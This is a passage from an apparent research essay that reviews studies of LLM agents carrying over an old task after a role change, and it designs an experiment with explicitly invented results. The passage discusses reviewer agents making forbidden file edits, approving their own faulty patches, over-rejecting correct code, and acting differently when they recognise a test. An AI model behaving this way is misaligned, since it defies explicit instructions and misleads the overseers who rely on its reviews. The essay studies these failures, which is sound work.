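A summary restores some of the lost information, but it didn't improve on clearing alone. Wan and colleagues conclude that clearing helps mainly by reducing imitation. But clearing also removes old mistakes and shortens the context, and it lowered diagonal attention by only about 7%. GPT-4o-mini, however, did best with its full history in two of the eight environments, scoring 62.0 against 54.5 with clearing on household tasks and 45.5 against 39.8 on web shopping.

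The researchers also trained models to copy less. At each step, they had a model choose one action with a long history in view and another with a short one, then trained it to prefer the short-history action, without anyone judging which was better. Diagonal attention in Qwen3-8B fell by about 11%, and its average score with the full history rose from 54.4 to 59.0. Llama 3.1 8B did not improve with the full history (48.3 before training and 47.9 after). Because the training changed the models' choice of actions as well as their attention, this result doesn't establish that the diagonal pattern causes the copying. Testing that would require blocking the pattern directly and checking whether the agent stops repeating itself.

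If copying explains carry-over, a reviewer should resemble the executor mostly in the form of its turns, such as their layout, length and order of tool calls. The resemblance should be stronger after many similar turns than after a few varied ones, and should fade once the reviewer has written several turns in a new form. The purpose of the earlier edits should make no difference. Copying also gives little reason to expect a reviewer to approve a bad patch, unless the executor had praised the patch in earlier turns.

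Clearing the whole context is a crude remedy, because a reviewer still needs the requirements. *Switch-SWE* (2026) found that coding agents solved fewer tasks when they switched between unfinished ones, even though each task had its own preserved copy of the code. When one agent returned to a task, it planned to collect changes from the other tasks' copies too. The proposed remedy selects the parts of the history that concern the current task and adds a written record of that task's requirements and progress.

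### Continuing without a goal

Earlier turns can also make a particular next step look obvious. An agent that has picked up a book and walked to a shelf will probably put the book on the shelf, even if it has no earlier example to copy.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, tested whether agents need a task at all to continue like this. They took partly finished runs from simulated households, science laboratories and web shops, and replaced the task description with "xxxx". They kept the record of actions and results but removed the earlier reasoning, which might have revealed the goal. The prompt explicitly allowed the agent to ask a question instead of acting. GPT-5.6 Sol still acted in 81.3% of its responses in the household, 36.7% in the laboratory and 94.6% in the shop. In household situations where the next step looked obvious, it acted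 99.7% of the time, compared with 28.9% where it still had to choose.

So an agent can continue old work even after the old instruction has left its context. It may have inferred a plausible goal from its earlier actions without retaining the original one.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned small models on recorded runs. Repeatedly during training, they replaced the task with a different, complete one that made the next recorded action wrong. As training went on, most models chose the recorded action more often and paid less attention to the task description. One version of Qwen3-8B, trained to restate its task before acting, correctly wrote that two phones belonged in the safe and then put one in a drawer. The drifting agents that correctly named their new goal made a similar mistake. As in the goal reversal test, though, nobody told the models that the task had changed.

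Liu and colleagues suggest that training on recorded runs causes the problem. If the last few steps nearly always reveal the next one, a model can learn to predict it without using the task description. During fine-tuning, they penalized the model when swapping the task description changed its predictions less than it had before fine-tuning. With the penalty, attention to the task description rose, and Qwen3-8B's average success rate on unfamiliar kinds of task was 47.6%, compared with 42.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty targeted predictions rather than attention, so the higher attention may be a by-product of the improvement.

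### States that persist between turns

Simhi, Barez and colleagues looked for persistence in behaviour and in internal states together. In *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026), they studied three behaviours: refusing a request, giving way to the user's opinion (sycophancy) and giving a wrong answer (hallucination). They treated a conversation as a two-state Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each state depends only on the state just before it. For refusal, the two states are refusing and not refusing. Their measure of persistence is the trace:

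trace = P(refuse after refusing) + P(answer after answering)

If the previous reply makes no difference, the model refuses with some probability *p* and answers with probability 1 – *p*, which add up to a trace of 1. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, three open models refused after a refusal 90% of the time and answered after an answer 67% of the time, for a trace of 0.90 + 0.67 = 1.57. They refused 33% of the time after answering, 57 percentage points less often than after refusing. If only the previous reply mattered, this gap would be multiplied by 0.57 each turn, falling to 32 points after two turns and 19 after three. The actual influence lasted slightly longer because replies two and three turns back had some effect of their own.

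The researchers recorded activations at the first token of each answer, averaged them separately for answers with and without the behaviour, and measured the angle between the two averages. The table shows both measures, with a further test in the last column.

| Behaviour and test set | Average trace, three models | Angle between states | Trace for Llama 3.1 8B, same question |
|---|---|---|---|
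| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 43–67° | 1.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 34–54° | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, user is right | 1.33 | 15–28° | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, user is wrong | 1.14 | 23–28° | 1.13 |
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 10–12° | 1.03 |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 6–14° | 1.03 |

Across all combinations of model and test set, the trace and the angle had a rank correlation of 0.78, where 1 would mean that both measures gave the same ranking. Simhi and colleagues call this a geometric trap. In their account, a model in one state has to move a long way to reach the other and may stop partway.

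The order of the questions could explain much of the persistence more simply. The researchers had arranged each conversation so that similar questions followed one another. A model that receives two requests in a row for help with a weapon should refuse both, even if it has no memory of the first. When the researchers shuffled the questions, the persistence largely disappeared. They take this to mean that a change of topic breaks the influence of earlier states, but shuffling would have had the same effect if the similarity of the questions had produced the persistence.

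The last column comes from a fairer comparison, in which the question was the same and only the model's previous behaviour differed. The traces for refusal are close to 1, but most results still show some effect of history. This test covered one model and only questions that had followed both kinds of reply.

Shuffling the questions removed the persistence but left the angles about the same size, so a large angle alone is not enough to make behaviour persist. On SORRY-Bench, which tested one of the most persistent behaviours, models that changed state moved about 94% of the way to the new one, so little of the old state could have remained. Simhi and colleagues measured the angles without altering them, so the correlation cannot show that the geometry causes the behaviour.

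The clock-change review keeps the same topic, complaint, files and patch, so the role change may not wipe out persistence as the shuffling result might suggest. On Simhi and colleagues' reading, an old state should survive this switch better than a switch to reviewing unrelated code, much as people have more trouble when two tasks use the same items. If the state persisted, the reviewer's activations would fall somewhere between those of an executor and those of a reviewer in a fresh session. The comparison with refusal is limited, however, because refusing is a way of responding rather than a job, and a model that refuses twice has no unfinished goal.

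### A compact representation of the task

Suppose a prompt gives the pairs "true, false" and "hot, cold", followed by "tall". A capable model will answer "short", though nothing in the prompt mentions opposites. Hendel, Geva and Globerson showed in 2023 that a model's activations at a single token can capture a task inferred this way, and they called the result a task vector. In 2024 Todd and colleagues described function vectors, which capture a task similarly by combining the outputs of several attention heads.

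To test a task vector, researchers run the model on a prompt with examples and record its activations in a middle layer at the last token before the answer. Then they run it on a new word with no examples, replace the activations at the matching token with the recorded ones, and check whether the model gives that word's opposite. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) defines the vector as successful if the model does better than it would with no examples and nearly as well as it would with them. This is causal evidence because the researchers change only the activations, and the model's task changes with them.

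A task vector is the closest thing in a model to what psychologists call a task set. If an agent formed a task vector for fixing bugs and it stayed active after the agent's role changed, that would be almost literally task-set inertia.

The evidence so far suggests that task vectors do not stay active. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) examined three Gemma 3 models at different points in a prompt. A simple classifier could identify which of 14 tasks a model was doing from the activations at almost any formatting token, such as the "Q" before each question. But moving the activations from most of those tokens to a new prompt had no effect. Only the token just before an answer reliably held a vector that could make the model do the task.

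They also gave the models prompts that required a different task for each word in a list. The vector from just before the answer usually supported only the first task. Vectors for the later tasks formed at the commas, shortly before they were needed, although moving those vectors alone did not fully restore the later tasks. So the first task vector did not persist and interfere with the second task. However, the examples in the prompt had shown the whole sequence of tasks, so the model could predict each switch. An agent usually has no such warning of a role change.

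More examples produced more effective vectors in 12 of the 14 tasks. If an agent's turns work like examples, twenty turns of fixing could produce a strong vector for fixing each time the agent is about to act, even if no such vector exists in between. This is closer to the idea that familiar items revive an old task in people than to the idea that a task set lingers. Lapses would then be intermittent, and most likely when the executor used to edit, such as just after a failed test.

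Finding traces of "fixing" in a reviewer's activations would not be enough, because a model can represent a task without acting on it. *Causeway* (2026) found this in robots. When the researchers changed a robot's instruction mid-task, the control model's representation of the text always reflected the change. But as the arm approached an object, the new instruction's effect on the movement fell to between a tenth and a hundredth of its initial size. Adjusting the activations directly made the robot respond again, so the model was still able to act on the new instruction.

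Task vectors may be too simple for agents. Li and colleagues moved activations at one token in one layer, and nearly all their tasks had answers of a few words. Even then, the method recovered less than half of the models' accuracy on two counting tasks. Over thousands of tokens, a reviewer has to keep to a goal, a standard and a ban on editing, and a single vector may not be able to represent all of that.

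### Attention as a means of control

Perhaps a role change fails because the new instruction gets too little attention. A head calculates a score for every token and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of a token = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

Suppose an attention head assigns a score of 5 to the instruction to review and 0 to every other token. Among 100 other tokens, the instruction gets 60% of the weight. Among 1,000 it gets 13%, and among 10,000 only 1.5%. No token's weight reaches zero, so attention can reduce the old task's influence but cannot eliminate it. However, a head could compensate by giving the instruction a higher score. A score of 10 would raise its weight among 10,000 tokens to 69%.

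Patel, Wang and Fan argue that this soft weighting is no substitute for executive control, the ability to prioritise a goal and suppress whatever competes with it. They tested models on the Stroop task, using pictures of colour words in mismatched ink. According to EurekAlert!'s *AI fails classic attention test*, GPT-4o named the ink colours correctly 91% of the time in lists of five words, 57% in lists of ten and 15% in lists of forty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was stable up to twenty words but fell to 24% at forty. The models could still read the words almost perfectly, according to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, and accuracy stayed excellent when word and ink matched.

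These models are old, and the researchers tested newer ones less thoroughly. TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* describes a smaller test in September 2025, in which GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did only slightly better, although GPT-5 could solve the task by writing and running code. Patel told Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, that more training data would probably let models handle longer lists. Larger models also seem to do better. In a text version of the task in *CogBattery* (2026), models wrongly answered with the word itself 37.6% of the time and people 4.2%, but the difference was only about 9 percentage points for models with at least 27 billion parameters.

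The Stroop results show that a model can fall back on a strong habit over a long list, but that habit comes from training rather than from an earlier task in the conversation. The results describe the models' answers, so they do not establish that attention causes the failure. Leins and colleagues cite this work as a possible explanation of persona drift but do not test that explanation.

Other evidence suggests that models can attend to the right item and still fail. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, showed models a series of letters and asked whether the current letter matched the one a certain number of places back. On most of the matches the models missed, the attention heads responsible for the task had attended to the correct letter. Sharpening their attention hardly helped. Suppressing information about the identity of the other letters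 improved performance in nearly every condition, so interference from those letters caused at least some of the errors. In very small models, limited precision was a problem with one layer of attention but not with two.

If this holds for role changes, a reviewer could attend to its new instruction and still act like an executor because of the rest of its context. Removing old material would then help more than emphasising the instruction. An instruction not to edit might even draw some attention to editing. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that some heads attended more to a concept when a prompt told the model to suppress it. But averaged over all heads, the effect was barely larger than when the prompt banned an unrelated concept, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

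### Is continuing a mistake?

An agent's past behaviour is evidence about what its user wants, and it is often reasonable to use it. Xie and colleagues proposed in 2022 that learning from examples in a prompt is a form of Bayesian inference. On this view, a model infers which task most likely produced the text so far and continues it. GPT-4o-mini scored better on household tasks and shopping when it had its full history, which fits this view because past turns can contain useful information as well as bad habits.

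Suppose the agent working on the clock-change bug has taken twenty turns, each three times as likely if its task is to fix the bug as if its task is to review. If the task never changes, the turns together favour fixing by 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion to one, and a short request for a review could hardly outweigh them. But if tasks can change, the old turns are evidence only of what the task used to be. Once the user has clearly ended that task, they provide almost no evidence about whether the agent should edit now.

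Whether continuing a task is reasonable therefore depends partly on how often tasks change in the text a model learned from. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch to predict numbers from examples. Every training sequence followed a single rule, either linear or quadratic. They then gave the models up to twenty linear examples, followed by up to twenty quadratic ones, and tested them on another quadratic value. Predictions got worse with more linear examples and better with more quadratic ones, though each added quadratic example helped less than the one before.

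Rød and colleagues call this interference, which is accurate for the test. But relying on the early examples was a reasonable way to predict for a model that had never seen the rule change within a sequence. Models trained on the two rules in random order handled the switch worst. Those trained last on the rule they needed recovered fastest, possibly because they had forgotten the other rule and so had less to mislead them.

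The Bayesian view can hardly justify another edit after an explicit message that the fixing is over, unless the model learned from conversations in which people rarely meant such messages literally. The model would then be inferring from poor assumptions, and its behaviour could look exactly like task-set inertia from the outside.

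## How can the effect be tested in an executor turned reviewer?

To isolate task-set inertia, an experimenter has to independently vary what an agent was doing before it became a reviewer and who wrote the patch it reviews. If agents that have been fixing bugs approve more of a colleague's faulty patches than agents that have been reviewing, favouritism towards their own work cannot be the reason. Khullar and colleagues varied who wrote a patch and who appeared to have written it, but their models had no long history as executors. Nobody seems to have run the full experiment, so every setting and result given for it is invented.

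### Earlier role and author

In each conversation, an agent first receives a bug report and writes a patch in a single reply. For the next twenty turns, it either fixes other bugs in the same project or reviews other people's patches. The user then tells the agent to review a patch and not to change any files. This patch is either the one the agent wrote at the start or one by another model. Agents that were already reviewing get the same message, so both groups are interrupted in the same way.

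Every agent writes an opening patch, because an agent that had only ever reviewed would have no work of its own to review. The groups then differ only in what they do next and in whose patch they review. About half the patches in the reviewing history should be faulty, because an agent that has just approved twenty patches in a row may approve the next one out of habit.

In a fifth condition, an agent reviews another model's patch in a fresh session. The agent needs the original bug report as well as the patch. Song's comparison changed both the session and the information available, because the reviewer in the fresh session saw only the finished work, while the reviewer in the original session could also see the request.

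Half the patches under review are faulty, as established by tests. The most useful faulty patches resemble the clock-change patch, which is wrong but passes all the existing tests. Such patches are common. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for the bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, and these rejected 19.78% of the patches by leading agents that had passed the old tests.

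The table gives invented results for four of the five conditions.

| Earlier work | Author of the patch | Faulty patches approved (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| None (fresh session) | Another model | 20% |
| Reviewing | Another model | 22% |
| Executing | Another model | 30% |
| Executing | The agent itself | 42% |

The gap between the first row and the last is 22 points, and it splits into three steps:

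42 – 20 = (22 – 20) + (30 – 22) + (42 – 30) = 2 + 8 + 12

A long history of any kind adds 2 points. If the agent was an executor instead of a reviewer during that history, that adds another 8, which is the switch cost and where inertia would appear. Reviewing the agent's own patch adds another 12. Someone who compared only a fresh session with the original session would find a 22-point difference and might well attribute all of it to inertia.

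In the remaining condition, an agent that has been reviewing then reviews its own patch, which shows whether role and authorship act separately. Song could not test whether using a different model and using a fresh session interact, because no reviewer running on a different model could see the original conversation.

Suppose this last group approves 34% of its own faulty patches (also invented). Authorship adds 12 points after either kind of work, so the split between role and authorship holds. If the group approves 26% instead, authorship adds 4 points after reviewing but 12 after executing, and the 20 points between 22% and 42% have no unique division. Changing the role first attributes 8 points to the role and 12 to authorship, while changing the author first attributes 4 to authorship and 16 to the role. The experimenter should report this interaction instead of choosing a split. The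 interaction would also be interesting because an agent still trying to get its work accepted should be most lenient towards its own patch.

In this design, the agent spends its twenty executing turns on other bugs, which avoids a confound but leaves out part of the original problem. A further condition could have the agent spend all twenty turns on the patch it later reviews. An approval rate above 42% in that condition would suggest that something about that job carries over into the review, such as its goal or the agent's reading of those files.

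### Comparing authors fairly

An agent's own patches and another model's patches are different patches, and one set may have errors that are harder to spot. Two models, A and B, can solve this by reviewing each other's work as well as their own:

authorship effect = ½ × [(A's approval of A – A's approval of B) + (B's approval of B – B's approval of A)]

In an invented example, model A approves 42% of its own faulty patches and 30% of B's, while B approves 36% of its own and 32% of A's. The gaps are 12 and 4 points, so the effect is their average, 8 points. The other 4 points of A's apparent favouritism come from its errors being harder to find than B's. Each model's patches count once as its own and once as the other's, so a constant difference in difficulty cancels out. A constant difference in the reviewers' strictness also cancels out.

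Even the corrected figure includes repeated mistakes, such as when the model misreads "when the clocks change" while writing a patch and again while reviewing it. To measure these, the experimenter can have the model write a patch in a separate session and present it as a colleague's. In an invented example where all the patches are equally difficult, agents approve 30% of another model's faulty patches, 36% of their own when disguised as a colleague's, and 42% of their own when they can see that they wrote them. Repeated mistakes then account for 6 percentage points, and agents recognizing their own work accounts for the other 6.

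### Leniency or poor detection?

An agent may approve more faulty patches because it can't tell them from sound ones, or because it needs more evidence before it flags a patch. Researchers can separate these possibilities by also counting how often the agent flags sound patches and applying signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for experiments on perception.

Signal detection theory assumes that each patch gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that it is faulty. These amounts form one bell curve for sound patches and another, with a higher average, for faulty ones. The reviewer flags a patch when the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A higher *c* means the reviewer is more reluctant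 to flag patches.

d′ = z(share of faulty patches flagged) – z(share of sound patches flagged)

c = –½ × [z(share of faulty patches flagged) + z(share of sound patches flagged)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.1) is –1.28. An agent that flags 80% of faulty patches and 10% of sound ones therefore has a d′ of 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. The table compares this agent with two possible results for an executor turned reviewer.

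| Invented result | Faulty patches flagged | Sound patches flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| After executing, first possibility | 70% | 5% | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| After executing, second possibility | 70% | 17% | 1.48 | 0.21 |

Both executors approve 30% of the faulty patches. The one that flags 5% of sound patches distinguishes good patches from bad about as well as before but is more lenient, which could result from an old goal of getting patches accepted. The other flags 17% of sound patches. It is no more lenient than before but is worse at detecting faults, as one would expect if it had lost track of the requirements in a long context.

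The distinction matters in real reviews. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review the same 90 patches, 55 wrong and 35 correct, in fresh sessions at low, medium and high effort. The effort setting controls how much work a model does before it answers. Going from low to medium effort, Haiku 5.5 became harsher rather than more perceptive. It rejected 8 more of the wrong patches, but it also rejected 7 of the correct ones instead of 2. By the formulas, its d′ fell from 0.80 to 0.49 and its criterion from 1.18 to 0.60. Opus 5.5 did improve between low and high effort, with its d′ rising from 1.13 to 1.69 while it rejected 2 correct patches each time. All these values are rough because there were only 35 correct patches.

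Including sound patches in the test also helps identify an agent that rejects nearly everything. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often judge correct code to be wrong. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* replicated that work with newer models and the original scoring. Its reviewers rejected 20.3% of the programs labelled correct, compared with an average of 60.7% in the original results.

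The formulas assume that the two bell curves are equally wide, which may be false for language models. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three small models on factual questions and estimated the ratio of the widths, *s*. Equal widths would give a ratio of 1, but most of the estimates were between 0.52 and 0.84. A different measure allows for this:

dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [s × z(faulty flagged) – z(sound flagged)]

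With a ratio of 0.6, the fresh session in the invented example scores 2.17 and the lenient executor 2.38, so the executor would now seem slightly better at detecting faults. Ratios from trivia questions may not apply to code review, so the experimenter should also ask for a rating from 0 to 10 and estimate the widths from the ratings. The ratings also give the AUROC that Khullar and colleagues used, which does not assume any shape for the curves.

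### Controls for the other explanations

Even the 8-point difference between agents that had been executing and agents that had been reviewing measures only carry-over, and inertia is just one of several possible causes.

Some agents get meaningless text of equal length in place of the twenty turns. If this filler raises approval as much as a history of executing does, context length is enough to explain the effect.

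One test is to paste the executor's turns into a user message, labelled as the log of another agent's session. The agent then has the same information but has not done the work itself. It might, for instance, have learned from the log that the project's tests are usually reliable, and so trust a patch that passes them. If the agent approves patches as often as it does after doing the work itself, this kind of information explains the approvals better than inertia from the old role does.

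One test is to cancel the old task explicitly. Whoever set that task tells one group of agents only "Now review this patch", and tells another that the fixing is over and will not resume. If only the first group is lenient, its leniency probably came from a reasonable belief that the old goal still held.

The test can vary whether the original task and the role change each appear in a system message or a user message. If agents are lenient only when a user tries to override a system message, they are following the instruction hierarchy.

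Twenty turns of practice at reviewing may make an agent a better reviewer, just as solved algebra questions helped some models in *LLM Task Interference*. To control for this, the experimenter gives every agent ten turns of each kind of work and varies only which kind comes last.

Copying is harder to rule out because the same twenty turns could produce either copying or inertia. One way is to keep those turns identical and change only the request that started them. In one version, the user asks for fixes that the company will accept, and in the other, for rough drafts that a colleague will rewrite. An agent that only copies the form of its earlier turns should review equally well in both versions. If it is more lenient in the first, the goal has some influence on its review.

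The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | More lenient to another's patch after executing than after reviewing? | More lenient still to its own patch? | If the history is a pasted document | If the old role is cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-set inertia | Yes | Possibly | Effect shrinks | Effect remains, at least in part |
| Favouring its own work | No | Yes | Effect disappears | Effect remains |
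| Repeating a misreading | No | Yes, even if it doesn't recognise the patch | Effect remains | Effect remains |
| Copying earlier turns | Probably not, but it may edit files or keep the old format | No, unless it praised the patch earlier | Effect shrinks | Effect remains |
| Long context | No, both histories do equal harm | No | Effect remains | Effect remains |
| Conflicting instructions | Yes | No | Effect disappears | Effect disappears |
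| Reasonable misreading of the request | Yes | No | Effect shrinks | Effect disappears |

No single column is enough to identify inertia. The evidence would be most convincing if the reviewer were lenient towards another model's patch and this leniency persisted after cancellation, shrank when the history was presented as a document, and depended on the goal of the earlier work. Several causes may also operate together, in which case the experiment can only estimate how much of the effect each control removes.

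### Turns, reasoning and direction

If an old task set strengthens with use, an agent should review more leniently after 80 executor turns than after 5 (both numbers are illustrative). The patch under review stays the same, so a longer history doesn't give the agent more old work to undo, unlike in the trading task of *Inherited Goal Drift*. Favouritism gives no reason to expect leniency to increase with the number of turns, because the agent wrote the patch at the start in every case. But a gradual increase would not distinguish inertia from copying, since more turns also give the agent more examples to copy.

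The experimenter can test whether preparation helps by letting the agent reason after the role change but before it sees the patch. Reasoning is likely to help any reviewer. Opus 5.5, with no earlier role to abandon, accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort. The test is therefore whether reasoning narrows the gap between agents that executed earlier and agents that reviewed earlier. As an invented example, suppose reasoning lowers approval from 30% to 22% after executing and from 22% to 14% after reviewing. Both groups have improved, but the switch cost is still 8 points. If approval after executing fell to 16% instead, the switch cost would be 2 points, and preparation would have removed most of it.

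The experimenter can also reverse the switch to separate the effect of the old role from the model's general habits. After an agent has reviewed for twenty turns, the experimenter tells it to fix a bug, then records how often it only describes the problem and how many turns pass before its first edit.

The experiment can also test a return to the first role, if it adds a third role such as writing documentation. One group of agents goes from executing to reviewing and back to executing, while another goes from documentation to reviewing to executing. People are slower to resume a task they have recently left, but a model might resume one more easily because it can imitate its earlier fixes, which are still in the context.

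Finally, the agent can review five patches in a row after the role change. If leniency is highest on the first patch and then fades, the agent is gradually adopting the new role. Leniency could also increase as the request to review moves further back in the context. The experimenter should vary the order of the patches so that a difficult one does not always come first.

### Forbidden edits and appeals to the old goal

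An agent may judge a patch fairly and still repair it. A program can detect this by comparing the project's files before and after each review and counting any change as a forbidden edit. Temporary test files outside the project should not count, since writing a test is a sensible way to review. Suppose agents that were previously executing edit files in 9% of reviews, and agents that were already reviewing do so in 6%. Only the difference of 3 percentage points is carry-over from executing, because the second group edited files without having been executors.

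Edits can also distort the approval rate. An agent might quietly correct the autumn error and then approve the patch, which is now correct. The experimenter should therefore score the verdict against the patch as the agent received it, and record the edit separately.

The reasons in a review can show which standard the agent applied. An agent that gives "The tests pass, so the ticket can be closed" as grounds for approval is appealing to the old goal, but a bare mention of passing tests does not count as such an appeal. Fresh sessions again provide the baseline.

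Whoever codes these reasons shouldn't know which condition a review came from. Shen and colleagues took a similar precaution when they classified the 27 rejections of correct patches. They mixed in 27 rejections of wrong patches so that the two models doing the coding could not tell which rejections were mistakes. They also checked whether each rejection of a wrong patch named the defect that the tests had found, and most did. Without such a check, an agent that rejected the clock-change patch over a badly named variable would get credit for finding the autumn error.

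### How many patches?

Suppose the experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 30% approval, with a 5% chance of a false positive. If the reviews are independent, each condition needs this many faulty patches:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.70) / (0.30 – 0.20)² ≈ 290

The first bracket reflects the 5% significance level and 80% power, and the second adds the variances of the two rates. But the 20% and 30% rates compare a fresh session with an executor. Testing for inertia means comparing 22% with 30%, which needs about 470 patches. Detecting the invented interaction, where authorship adds 4 points after reviewing and 12 after executing, needs about 1,000 patches.

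Using the same patches in every condition can greatly reduce the number needed. As an invented example, suppose agents approve 18% of the faulty patches in both conditions, another 2% only in the fresh session, and another 12% only after executing. The totals are still 20% and 30%, but the verdicts differ on only 14% of patches. The variance of the difference is 0.14 – 0.10² = 0.13, and about 100 patches are enough. Pairing helps because some patches are easy or hard to judge whatever the agent did before, and that shared difficulty cancels out of the difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this kind of pairing whenever two models answer the same questions.

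Running each review several times can help too. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that in paired comparisons, random variation in a model's answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. In one of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Repetition helps less when the verdicts vary little. When Shen and colleagues had Opus 5.5 repeat 20 reviews at high effort, none of its verdicts changed.

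Lowering the temperature setting makes a model's output less random, but it is a poor substitute for repetition. Miller shows that it can increase the noise between questions or bias the score. In Cacioli's experiment, changing the temperature altered both sensitivity and the criterion, which the new experiment has to distinguish.

Patches for the same bug are not independent, and neither are reviews that branch from one saved history. Ye treated each shared history as a single unit when calculating uncertainty, and the same approach would work here. Ignoring this grouping can make results look much more precise than they are. In one reading test that Miller examined, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. *evalci* (2026), a statistics library, does the simple calculation for two rates and can run simulations when items are linked across conditions.

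Finding no difference between the groups would not rule out a switch cost. If each group reviewed 290 faulty patches and approved 20% of them, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 6.5 percentage points either way, so the experiment could easily miss a real switch cost of 5 points. The experimenter should decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, then test whether the true difference is within that limit.

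*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes two further checks that Kaplan used in an earlier study of output quality. One compared two samples from the same model, which should show no difference. The other included a change known to have an effect, which the test should detect. In the new experiment, the known change could be an instruction to approve any patch that passes the existing tests.

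Five conditions, each with 290 faulty and 290 sound patches, would require 2,900 reviews. These would cost about $270 at the average price Shen and colleagues paid for Opus 5.5 at medium effort. The long histories would add to this, probably by a lot.

### Problems that could mislead the experimenter

The test can miss the effect if the faulty patches are too easy to catch. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, reviewers accepted only about 1% of short buggy programs. If inertia raised the approval rate by half, a 20% rate would rise to 30%, but a 1% rate would rise only to 1.5%, and detecting that smaller change would take about 7,700 patches per condition. An agent that flags every faulty patch also makes d′ infinite. A standard correction adds half a case to the number flagged and one to the total, which makes d′ finite but cannot recover a difference that didn't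 show up because the patches were too easy.

The harder the patches, the less certain it is which ones are faulty. Shen and colleagues rechecked all 90 of their labels against written rules and changed 11. They rechecked every label because, if they had rechecked only those a reviewer disagreed with, every change would have favoured the reviewer. For 32 of the 55 patches labelled wrong, a model judged that the bug report might not require what the failing test checked. When these patches were excluded, the advantage of high effort over low effort was no longer statistically significant under their test for any of the three models. In an experiment on role changes, labelling such patches as faulty would make correct approvals look lenient.

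Agents may also know the right answer from training. Given only the bug reports, Opus 5.5 reproduced 67% of the changed lines in the official fixes, excluding lines that appeared in the reports. When its reviews seemed to rely on memory of the official fix, it accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% otherwise, though harder patches might explain this difference. Testing on recent bugs from private projects would prevent agents from relying on remembered fixes.

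Prefilled histories give every agent identical turns, but an agent may notice that it did not write them. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted answers that contradicted Claude Opus 4.5's stable preferences. When asked, the model identified between 9% and 35% of them as not its own, depending on where they appeared, and never disowned a genuine answer. Models often returned to their usual preference without reporting anything odd, so an agent's failure to object is poor evidence that it accepts a history as its own.

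In coding histories, some models were more likely to claim successful work as their own than failed work. This would be a problem here, because agents might disown the faulty patches that the experimenter expects them to judge leniently. Hidden formatting marks left by the software that reloaded the messages also changed the models' answers.

It is safer to let each agent do its own twenty turns than to prefill them, then save the conversation and branch every later condition from that point. Ye did this with tool histories. The control that changes only the original request still needs prefilled turns. In that control, the experimenter can ask the agent, in a separate copy of the context, whether it wrote the earlier messages, and check whether its answer predicts leniency.

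Agents may behave differently if they recognise a test. Studies collected in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) found that this recognition can change safety-relevant behaviour, though the size and direction of the change vary between models. Ye searched the agents' reasoning for references to a benchmark, test or experiment and found them in none of 35,095 passages from DeepSeek V4 Pro and in 37 of 44,240 from MiMo-V2.5. These low counts are reassuring, but the search would miss cases where a model recognised the test without writing that down, which may happen.

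Agents' recognition that they are being tested biases the results most when it differs between conditions. A lone patch in a fresh session looks more like a test than a patch that arrives after twenty turns of ordinary work, so an agent in a fresh session might be unusually careful. This would inflate the 2 points attributed to having a history. The 8-point difference between agents that had been executing and agents that had been reviewing should be less affected, because both would have worked for twenty turns.
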